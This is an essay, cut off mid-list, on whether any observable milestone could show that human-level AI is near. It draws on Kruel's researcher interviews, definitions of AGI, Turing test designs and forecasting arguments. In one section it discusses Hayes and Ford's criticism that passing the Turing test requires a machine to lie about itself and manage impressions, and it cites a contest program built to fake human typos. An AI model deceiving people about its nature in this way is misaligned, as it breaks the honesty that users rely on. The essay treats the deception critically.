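# Milestones on the way to human-level machine intelligence: can any event show that it is near?

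## The question and its terms

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most human intellectual work about as well as humans can. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and whether any observable achievement would show beforehand that it is close. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong under the name XiXiDu, began emailing researchers to ask whether they could "think of any milestone such that if it were ever reached" they "would expect human-level machine intelligence to be developed within five years thereafter". Tim Finin, a computer scientist, named passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test, in which a judge may converse about anything and must try to tell the machine from a human. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories named a robot's ability to learn from experience in a complex and unstructured environment, but put human-level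 AI perhaps 20 years after that. Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, denied that AI has milestones.

### Who answered, and how

Kruel told the people he emailed that he was not a journalist and was "conducting an informal interview for a community blog". Gyrodiot reproduced the email in full in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020). AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, counted 37 interviewees in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). It sorted 27 of them by occupation into 10 researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, now the more common name for roughly the same thing as human-level AI), 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three people who fitted none of these labels. The interviewees in Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI* include the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the statistician Larry Wasserman and Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI.

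Kruel had no sampling plan, as he told readers who asked. He wrote to people who had many citations or Wikipedia entries, who turned up in his searches for technical keywords, or whom readers suggested. Marvin Minsky, the first person he contacted, never replied. Eleven others sent short replies, mostly refusals, which Kruel published without names. One wrote that speculation about AI was a waste of time, and another wrote that "human level AI" would never be a single event anyone could point to. The people who most doubted that the question could be answered were therefore among the most likely to decline.

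The answers were not independent either. Kruel's email listed earlier interviewees, Rohrer mentioned having read some of their replies, and Peter Bentley of University College London answered partly by saying he agreed with Hayes. Kruel also changed the wording. He first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", then about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and later added "or better, perhaps unevenly" after a reader objected that no machine would match humans evenly. Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3* includes replies to both old and new questions. The last version of the questionnaire leaves out the milestone question, so only some of the 37 were asked it.

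*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), by contrast, reports a survey designed to represent a profession. Its population was everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Invitations that did not mention the subject went to 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) replied. Grace and colleagues then compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Kruel's series does not allow this kind of analysis, so a statement such as "a third of experts think AI has no milestones" would be meaningless if based on his replies.

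The series is still useful as a record of opinions and of the reasons some respondents gave for them. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had questioned his Princeton colleagues in a similar way in 2001, pointed out a limit even to that use. In Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he remarked that one learns more from such surveys about "the mental state of researchers" than about whether the predictions are right.

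### Three definitions of the end point

Several respondents objected to the term "human-level" before they got to the question about milestones. Hayes thought intelligence too many-sided to have a level as the sea does. William Uther, another of Kruel's interviewees, objected that the phrase treats intelligence as a single quantity, even though machines already beat the best chess players while no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. The objection matters for milestones because nobody can say that an event will come five years before human-level AI without saying what would count as human-level AI.

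For Kruel, Nilsson defined the end point as AI that performs around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. This put a number on the "employment test" he had proposed years earlier to replace the Turing test. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks the employment test as more demanding than two others, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house or takes a degree at a human university. As LessWrong readers noticed at the time, the 80% figure is ambiguous. An occupation with a single worker could count as much as teaching, or occupations could be weighted by the number of people in them, in which case the total shifts as machines take over jobs.

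Surveys have mostly used a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than the definition in an earlier survey, which required only a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The forecasts were very sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which they regarded as logically similar, the average forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years rather than 45.

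A more recent approach, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's skills. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely tested model of human intelligence. The AI takes versions of the tests that psychologists give to people and receives a score from 0% to 100%, with AGI at 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on judging claims of AGI one definition at a time, concludes that the systems evaluated in 2025 do not pass. Their profile is "jagged", with strong results on knowledge and weak results on some basic functions, such as storing long-term memories.

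The three definitions lead to different conclusions about a system that is better than any human at mathematics but cannot run a small business. Such a system is plausible. In December 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by giving them real commercial work, published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had bank accounts, a payment system, web hosting, email and the ability to create further AI agents, but no human help. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little on advertising, but it sold nothing. Three months earlier, OpenAI had launched its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with what the company described as state-of-the-art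 performance in mathematics and scientific research, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The result should be discounted somewhat, because few new shops of any kind would break even in 77 hours. The Ukrainian outlet GSMinfo, in *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, put total revenue at $826 and reported that the models fulfilled all twelve paid orders. It also reported Andon Labs' warning that five businesses per model are too few to rank the models. A longer trial with an older model went no better. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes a San Francisco shop that was down $62,000 after four months under an AI manager, which had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

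Under the HLMI definition, the system falls short if people run small businesses better than it does, however good it is at mathematics. Under Nilsson's definition it might still pass, since shopkeeping could fall within the 20% of jobs that he allowed machines to fail at. That would be a generous reading, because many other jobs also involve pricing, purchasing and dealing with customers. The psychological definition requires the system to reach the human standard across the whole profile, so superhuman mathematics cannot offset a weakness elsewhere on it. But running a business is not on the profile, so a system could in principle score 100% and still lose money as a shopkeeper. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency, that is, acting toward a goal on one's own. Today's shortfalls in memory and in management may also be connected.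 An employee at the San Francisco shop complained that the AI manager "forgets things", though one employee's remark is thin evidence of a connection.

Kruel's later wording would lead to yet another verdict. It covers science, mathematics, engineering and programming, so a machine could meet it without selling anything.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observed that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Without any of these, no one can show whether they are right.

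### Three things a milestone can be

Kruel's question is worth asking if "milestone" means an achievement specific enough for observers to agree on whether and when it happened. People have used the word for achievements with three different roles. An arrival test shows that human-level AI already exists. An advance sign shows that it will follow within a stated time, called the lead time. A cause speeds up the remaining work, whether or not anyone recognizes it as a sign.

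Kruel asked for an advance sign with a lead time of up to five years. He wanted an event M such that the probability of human-level AI within five years, given M, is high. An arrival test technically qualifies, because a lead time of zero is less than five years, but it gives no warning. Many of the replies are arrival tests or close to them.

| Respondent | Milestone named | What the reply amounts to |
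|---|---|---|
| Tim Finin | A well-constructed, open-ended Turing test | An arrival test |
| Michael Littman | "Slightly subhuman intelligence" | Human-level AI, less a little |
| Hector Levesque | Reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old | One human ability, complete |
| Leo Pape | Soccer robots that beat professional players | One human ability, complete |
| Donald Loveland | A "pure" learning program that wins at *Jeopardy!* | An advance sign, offered with question marks |
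| Shane Legg | Learning a wide range of games from raw perception, and transferring understanding between them | An advance sign ("getting close"), with no number of years |
| Brandon Rohrer | A robot that learns in an unstructured environment | An advance sign, with a lead time of perhaps 20 years |
| Nils Nilsson | No single one | Many technologies, each with its own milestones |
| Pat Hayes | None | A denial that milestones exist |

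Finin and Littman describe something that is human-level AI or very close to it. Levesque and Pape describe one finished part of it, so their answers work as advance signs only if we assume the other parts would follow quickly. Rohrer understood what Kruel was asking and answered no, because 20 years is longer than the five Kruel specified. Kruel wanted an achievement that would be enough to expect human-level AI soon, but Nilsson's reply illustrates that an achievement can be necessary without being nearly enough. If human-level AI needs a dozen separate technologies, the arrival of one is little evidence about the other eleven.

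M must also raise the probability of human-level AI within five years, not merely leave it high, because someone who already expects it that soon will expect it after almost any event. The wording does not mention this condition. In 2012 it hardly needed stating, since few researchers expected human-level AI so soon.

None of the replies in the table presents the milestone as a cause, but the idea appears elsewhere in the interviews. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, told Kruel that anything able to read with understanding would become vastly more productive within "days, weeks or months". If Cohen was right, Levesque's young reader would be a cause as well as a sign, because a machine that understood text could teach itself much of the rest. Today the most discussed milestone of this kind is the automation of AI research. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organization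 that measures what AI models can do, mentions that progress might accelerate because systems short of AGI could substantially automate AI research and development.

Each kind of milestone needs its own evidence. An arrival test is flawed if a machine passes it but still lacks abilities that the definition includes. An advance sign is wrong if human-level AI does not follow within the stated time. That lead time is also hard to estimate, because human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once and there are no earlier cases to draw on. A claim about causes is easier to check early, because it implies a change of pace that researchers could start to measure before human-level AI arrives.

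### Separate events, and time remaining

Hayes told Kruel that there are no milestones because progress is slow but steady. The reply combines two questions that people often conflate, although answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether progress comes in discrete events, and the second is whether any event shows how much time is left.

If ability does rise steadily, no point along the way stands out, but each one helps show how far away human level is. When a system's ability is now a, human level is H, and ability grows by r each year, the time left is (H − a) / r years. This calculation assumes that a and H can be placed on one scale, which Hayes rejected, and that r stays constant.

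Littman gave a good example of how the second requirement can fail. Computer scientists had spent decades improving algorithms for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The obvious method takes about 2ⁿ steps for a puzzle with n variables, and newer methods take cⁿ steps for smaller and smaller values of c. Littman plotted c against time and found that a straight line fitted well and dropped below 1 in 2050. If the trend held, P would equal NP in that year, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. He found the exercise fun but did not put much stock in it. The smooth past trend gave no reason to think that c would keep falling to 1.

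Discrete events can be just as uninformative. One of Kruel's anonymous correspondents thought the field was at an impasse and would stay there until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a conceptual breakthrough. On this view, progress depends on a single large event that nothing signals beforehand. Littman took an intermediate position. He accepted that there are milestones but expected the late ones to look minor, and he thought the last five years before human-level AI would be "pretty boring", like a child's development between 12 and 17.

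There are four main views on Kruel's question. One is that passing a single demanding test would show that human-level AI is near. Another, which Hayes held, is that progress is gradual and has no milestones. Some people expect that nobody will agree on a sign in advance, and others watch for AI that does AI research. Which view to choose depends on four disputed points: whether success on one test carries over to other human abilities, whether robots that learn in unfamiliar places are a sign, whether AI ability rises smoothly or in jumps, and how much anyone can infer about timing from a milestone.

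## The view that one demanding test would show human-level AI is near

Tim Finin, Hector Levesque and Shane Legg each answered Kruel's milestone question in a line or two, and none of them explained why success on the test he named would mean that human-level AI was close. An argument for answers like theirs needs three premises:

1. No machine can pass the test without a broad set of abilities.
2. Those abilities are enough for most human work, or enough to learn it.
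3. Developers can add whatever is still missing within a few years.

All three premises have to hold, so small doubts about each add up. For someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, this argument supports only about 51% confidence in the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The first premise has a long history. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, René Descartes argued that reason is "a universal instrument", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could have enough parts to cope with everything that happens in life. Supporters of a decisive test use the same reasoning to argue that a machine that does respond sensibly to whatever comes up can hardly be relying on a separate trick for each case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a machine that could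 win Turing's game fairly would also do well at other tasks. He thought failure was less informative, since a machine could fail and still be good at a great deal.

The second premise is plausible because so much work is done through language. Accountants and programmers receive instructions in words and produce text, and newcomers learn much of these jobs by reading and asking questions. The premise is less plausible for nursing or roofing, and for any job where the hard part is keeping a project on track for months.

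The third premise is a forecast about research, so improving the test cannot make it true. But a test can be so demanding that a machine that passes it lacks little of human-level intelligence.

### What the proposed tests require

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts from a party game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human rather than a man from a woman.

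Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it lets an interrogator ask about almost any field of human activity, while looks and strength don't matter. In his sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The respondent declines to write the sonnet and takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers. The answer given, 105,621, is 100 too low, a mistake a person might make.

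Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. An interrogator could therefore still do better than chance. His original standard was different and compared the machine with a man playing the same part. Turing wanted to know whether any imaginable digital computer could play the game well. He did not offer it as a sign that anything else was about to follow, and it was later researchers who turned it into a milestone.

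Levesque's test, reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old, is harder than it sounds, because a machine would need a child's everyday knowledge of objects, people and motives, on whatever subject the story is about. For example, a child who reads that a boy left an ice cream in his schoolbag, and that his homework was ruined by lunchtime, knows that the ice cream melted even though the story doesn't say so.

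A 10-year-old cannot do most adult jobs, so this test depends heavily on the second premise. Paul Cohen's claim about machines that read with understanding offers a way to get from a child's abilities to an adult's. Each text such a machine understands gives it knowledge that makes harder texts easier, and it can read faster than any person, without stopping. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had proposed a similar tipping point in 1987, for systems that know enough to read for themselves. The process could stall if some meanings come only from contact with the physical world, and reading does not help with skills that nobody has written down. Cohen told Kruel that machines were still far from reading with understanding.

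This kind of understanding is also hard to test in a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, pointed out that people who design tests for humans assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A teacher who asks a child six questions about a story can reasonably assume most of the child's understanding without testing it. The same six answers from a machine are much weaker evidence that it understands the story, because that assumption may not hold.

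Legg's milestone requires a machine to learn a very wide range of games from raw perception, meaning the images and sounds a player gets rather than a list of where the pieces are. The machine must also transfer understanding, so that what it learned in one game helps it with another. A program that mastered a hundred games by starting from nothing each time would meet only the first condition. The second condition connects the games to work, because a machine that can apply its knowledge to an unfamiliar game might also be able to apply it to an unfamiliar job. It is unclear how far this would extend, since many jobs lack the rules and scores that games have.

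Nils Nilsson's employment test comes closest to human-level AI itself. It requires AI programs to be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", according to the proposal reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, and measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. Nilsson's lecture slides present it alongside the Turing test and list housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer among the sample jobs, so he plainly meant to include physical work. Partial credit is an advantage because observers can follow the fraction as it rises. But under the 80% definition that Nilsson gave Kruel, a machine that passed would already be human-level AI.

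Two newer proposals also test for work, but without the long list of jobs. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, argued that what an AI can say matters less than what it can achieve in the world. His Modern Turing Test, which requires an AI to make $1 million, would be hard to fake, and the models that lost money in Andon Labs's trial were nowhere near passing it. The first premise is the weak point, because people have made a million dollars with one narrow skill, such as trading, and a machine might do the same.

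The other proposal, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, keeps Turing's judge, who designs several days of computer-based work, such as training as a call-center operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. If the judge keeps the job secret, developers cannot prepare the machine for just one job, and the training period shows whether it can learn a job and not just do it. This tests part of the second premise directly.

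### What "well constructed" demands

Finin asked for a Turing test that was "well constructed" and "open ended" but did not define either phrase for Kruel. He presumably wanted to exclude contests like the Loebner Prize, which is based on Turing's game. The organizers of the first Loebner contest, in 1991, knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to a single topic. They also chose judges with no special expertise in computer science.

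A bet produced much stricter rules. The inventor Ray Kurzweil maintains that a computer will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor maintains that none will. Under the terms in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, appoints three judges and three people to compete against the computer. The judges must not know these people, even by reputation. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text chat for two hours each, a total of 24 hours. The interviews can cover any topic. Candidates may invent their life histories, so a computer does not fail merely because it has no human past.

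The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must declare it human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The length of the test matters because simple tricks tend to stop working in long conversations. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and replying with stock questions. The philosopher Ned Block noted in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations, but that people who set out to explore what it could do were rarely fooled for long. Two hours is 24 times as long as the questioning in Turing's prediction. The human rivals matter too, because they show how often the same judges mistake a person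 for a machine.

The rules require at least three trials in a session but still do not specify how many the computer must win, and they leave the choice of judges to the committee. The number of trials matters a lot, because a perfect imitator could fail a single trial and a somewhat worse one could pass by luck. If the computer imitates a human perfectly, judges who know that exactly one candidate is a machine can only pick one at random. Each of the three judges then has a 3/4 chance of picking a human by mistake, so the chance that at least two do so is 27/32, or about 84%. The ranking condition is harder to meet, because a perfect imitator is as likely as anyone else to finish in the bottom half. Leaving aside ties, which count in its favor, it would fail that condition half the time.

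Kapor's *Why I Think I Will Win* (KurzweilAI, 2002) stresses that the computer would have to communicate in text at least as competently as a person. Under the rules both men accepted, a computer that passes the test has already demonstrated human-level intelligence. The bet does not cover what might follow five years later.

### A machine that only looks up its answers

Block's main concern was whether a machine could pass with no intelligence at all. He asked readers to imagine every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. Programmers pick out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and store them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers,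 the machine looks for a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because anything clever in its replies came from the programmers.

The list would have to cover more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block took a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and supposed that an hour's test would use about 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. At the same rate, a two-hour interview under the Kurzweil and Kapor rules would need 10³⁰⁰⁰. Such a list may be too long for any machine to store, but Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. He added that the laws of physics might permit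 the machine, since a small space could hold unlimited information if matter were infinitely divisible.

A counterexample that is only logically possible can refute a definition, but it doesn't undermine a forecast. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made a similar point on Turing's behalf. They argued that Turing needed to claim only that a machine that does well in the game thinks in the actual world, not in every possible one. McDermott could not see what difference the possible worlds made. The distinction is decisive for Kruel's question, because a machine that is possible only in principle will not be the one that passes the test.

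McDermott himself objected to the comparison with a toaster. If cognitive science one day produces a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies as the model, much as programmers speed up software by working out results in advance. The table would have to store a delay for each keystroke, so that it took longer to answer 40,803 divided by 203 than 347 plus 702. Anyone who credited the model with thoughts would have little reason to deny them to the table. The argument depends on such a model being possible, which Block's supporters could dispute, but it does give people reason to be less confident in dismissing the table. McDermott also noted that the table works only if the organizers fix a time limit beforehand and the judges cannot compare notes, since the same table produces every conversation.

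A smaller machine is a more practical worry. Block suggested combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and aiming to do only as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Whether such a machine could fool a determined judge for two hours is an empirical question. The first premise depends on the answer, as does the value of Finin's phrase "well constructed".

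### Whether imitation is the right target

Pat Hayes, who told Kruel that AI has no milestones, had already attacked the best-known candidate, the Turing test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), he and Ford urged AI researchers to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books". They criticized both the test as an experiment and imitation as a goal.

The test is an experiment in which success means finding no difference between the machine and a person. If the judges find none, either the machine is intelligent or they failed to ask the right questions, and the result doesn't show which. Hayes and Kenneth Ford added that such a test can detect only complete success, so researchers can't use it to measure partial progress. These problems are serious but manageable. Medical researchers who want to show that two drugs work equally well decide beforehand how large a difference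 would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. Organizers of a Turing test could do the same with human rivals as the baseline, although they would need far more than three judges. They could also report how many judges the machine fooled and for how long, the measures Turing used in his prediction.

The criticism that the test requires a machine to imitate people is harder to answer. To pass, a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people, lie about itself and constantly manage the impression it makes. One winning program in the Loebner competition was built to mistype words and then correct them at human typing speed. Some judges in the same competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test would produce "an artificial con artist". Part of the test's difficulty therefore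 comes from skills that are useless in most jobs.

Hayes and Ford compared AI with flight. Inventors made little progress while they copied birds, and the Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, power and control as separate engineering problems. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but none can land on a branch or pass a test that requires it to be indistinguishable from a bird in flight. Similarly, Hayes and Ford expected a collection of AI techniques to be far too good at some things and far too bad at others to pass for human.

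If they were right, an AI could do most human jobs while any judge could identify it as a machine within minutes, because it answered too fast or knew too much. A machine would then pass the test only after human-level AI had arrived, or never. Turing conceded much of this in 1950. He called the objection that machines might think very differently from people a very strong one, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. So the flight analogy doesn't undermine the claim that a pass would be good evidence, but it does refute the inference that human-level AI must be far off because no machine has passed.

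Hayes and Ford also thought that AI should amplify human abilities, as hydraulic power amplifies muscles, and that nobody needs artificial people. Brynjolfsson (2022) later gave an economic version of the argument, describing a "Turing Trap" in which power is so concentrated that people without it cannot improve their position. These are reasons to build something other than an imitator of humans, but they do not show that the result would be uninformative if someone built an imitator and it passed the test.

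### Legg's second answer

Legg named one kind of achievement to Kruel in 2011, but twelve years later, as chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, he declined to name any. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Patel asked what a system would have to do for Legg to say it had reached human level, and suggested finishing the game *Minecraft* or getting a perfect score on a well-known benchmark. "There is no one thing that would do it," Legg replied. He wanted a comprehensive set of tests of the cognitive tasks people can typically do, with human performance on each for comparison. Once a system had passed them all, people should search for something that humans can clearly do and the machine cannot. If they found nothing, Legg would say "we're probably there".

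The change follows a change in how he thought about measurement. In his doctoral thesis Legg had tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever, human or not. In symbols, the measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is how well agent π performs in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and simple ones count for more. Learning a wide range of games is a natural test on this approach, because each game is a small environment. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg called the reference machine. A different choice changes the weights, and so can change which of two agents comes out as more intelligent. Legg told Patel that no choice is the universally right one, and that human intelligence in a human-like environment was the most natural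 reference point. On that view the relevant tasks are the ones people do, and there are too many of them for any single test.

A battery of tests does not need the first premise in its original form, because the examiners sample broad abilities directly instead of inferring them from one performance. But the final search for failures is open to the criticism that Hayes and Ford made of Turing's game, because it too ends with people not finding something that a more determined search might have found. Legg accepted that some gap could remain, but thought it would make no practical difference if nobody could find it with some effort.

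The larger problem is that Legg's revised standard gives no advance warning, because a system that passes every test and survives the search is already at human level. A battery of tests could still show that human-level AI is near if a system failed only a few of them and researchers knew how to fix those failures. Legg believed this was roughly the case in 2023. He told Patel that the models of the time could not follow streaming video and lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it. He expected memory to need a change of architecture but saw "relatively clear paths forward" for most of the shortcomings, which amounts to the third premise. Memory was still a weak point in 2025.

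Legg kept the same forecast when his milestone changed. He told Kruel there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he gave Patel the same estimate for AGI. He had based the date on the growth of computing power and data, so it did not depend on whether a machine learned to play games.

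## The view that progress is gradual and has no milestones

Like Legg, Nils Nilsson and Michael Littman gave dates but no usable advance sign. Nilsson told Kruel there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and Littman gave a 50% chance by 2062. Pat Hayes, who thought AI progress was slow but steady, told Kruel that there are no "magic bullets".

People who call progress gradual often treat four separate claims as one: that intelligence has no single scale, that it has many parts, that the last improvements will be barely noticeable, and that innovation of every kind comes in small pieces. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest, and each has different consequences for Kruel's question.

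### No single scale

Hayes objected to the idea of human-level intelligence itself. He told Kruel that machines had been superhuman in some ways for many years and were subhuman in others, though he preferred to call them non-human. He expected a self-driving car to drive far better than any person because it would not share human limits on attention and reaction time, but that would not make it an artificial human. If "human-level" meant a faithful copy of a person, he thought nobody would ever build one because it was probably close to impossible. Peter Bentley called human-level intelligence a largely meaningless phrase. He argued that every living species has been evolving for the same length of time and copes well with the problems of its own niche. He also said he wished AI were on course to produce something as clever as a frog.

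People can, however, compare two things without a single scale. A machine that matched humans at all of a hundred abilities would be at least as capable overall, whatever weight anyone gave to each ability. The lack of a scale matters when a machine is better than humans at some abilities and worse at others. Every machine so far has been like this, which is why the objection seems so strong, but future machines may not be.

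Hayes's phrase "slow but steady" is also hard to reconcile with his objection, because calling progress steady requires some way to compare one year's progress with the next. Perhaps he meant that each ability, taken separately, improves steadily. If so, an observer could track the abilities that matter most.

### Many parts, and dull last steps

Nilsson thought Kruel should have asked about each component of intelligence separately. He thought machines had already surpassed many human translators, and people in general at symbolic calculus, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He believed AGI needs many technologies. If so, the arrival of one is a useful warning only to someone who has the complete list and can see that few remain, and Nilsson offered no list. He did tell Kruel that Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Ng and others who were modeling how the brain's cortex learns were "on the right track".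 That was a good tip about which research was promising, but it didn't indicate how close AGI was.

David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, replied that human-level AI depends on the interaction of many capabilities. His claim is more pessimistic than Nilsson's, because engineers could finish every part and still have a machine that fails as a whole. The AI manager's handling of time off at the San Francisco shop may be an example, since answering a request and reading a staff schedule are each easy on their own.

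Littman also described intelligence as layers of interacting subsystems. He told Kruel that most of them are hard to get right, and that getting one right will improve the whole system very little, even though it brings the system a step closer to human level. His comparison with a child between 12 and 17 rests on this reasoning. If he was right, the signs become harder to detect as human-level AI gets closer, which makes five years' notice less likely.

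A 12-year-old and a 17-year-old may seem much alike next to a toddler, but an employer would hire only the older one. In the same way, a small gain in an AI system's ability can make it much more useful if reliability was what it lacked. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) is a joint statement by two groups of writers who disagree sharply about AI's long-term future. They agreed that an AI system might do well on average and still occasionally fail worse than any person would. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Getting rid of rare failures is the kind of late, unglamorous work that Littman had in mind. Outsiders would see few new abilities while it was going on, but once it was done, people could leave the machine to work alone.

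### Innovation in small pieces

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reasoned from the history of technology in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he asked how "lumpy" AI progress is likely to be, meaning whether it will come in a few large chunks or many small ones.

Hanson's most concrete evidence was how citations are spread across the papers that introduce research ideas. According to Hanson, the pattern is the same in every academic field. Most papers receive few citations, and the handful with the most account for a relatively small share of the total. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which speed or energy efficiency rises fairly smoothly and the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the improvement. Large ideas occur, but they usually need many small matching ones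 before they work, which smooths the overall pace of progress. Hanson saw no reason to expect AI to be different.

Citations are weak evidence on Hanson's question because they record how much attention researchers paid to a result, and a result can attract a lot of attention without improving any machine by much. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations do not reveal. He also accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was a lump, though in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. Direct measurements of jumps in AI performance are better evidence than citations from other fields.

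Lumpiness matters to Hanson because it determines how likely an early surprise is. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 2.5% over the next five years. If it instead depends on 100 similar steps in sequence, each taking two years on average, lucky and unlucky steps mostly cancel out. The typical error in the forecast then falls from 200 years to about 20, and the chance of finishing within five years is practically zero. The hundred steps are only an illustration, but the 200 years is Hanson's figure, and he expected gradual progress to take perhaps 10% more or less time than average.

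The calculation needs an estimate of the distance left. Hanson based his on researchers with long and broad experience, who he thought agreed that AI was not close. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and said he would be very surprised to find anyone with that experience who thought it was almost here. Such people are easier to find now. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. Hassabis has a commercial interest in AI, so his forecast deserves some discount. Still, if experienced researchers think only a few small steps remain, Hanson's method produces a short forecast.

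### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor shifted the argument from how AI develops to how it affects the world. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025, they argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects when AI reaches it, so businesses and governments will have no reason to change their plans if a company announces that it has built AGI.

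Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project's goal made sense as a milestone because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and because the bomb had immediate effects. It contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then changed relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI will have neither property.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects will be slow because a capability takes a lot of work to put into widespread use after it is invented. Companies have to turn models into useful products, train their staff and then reorganize the work. Legislators may have to change the law. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it continued. Narayanan and Kapoor added that the invention of steam power was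 not enough to start an industrial revolution in the Roman Empire.

As for recognizing AGI, they divided its many definitions into three kinds and found a fault in each:

- Definitions based on effects, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world and not a machine. No laboratory can test for them. An AI cannot replace a medical researcher, for example, if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people.
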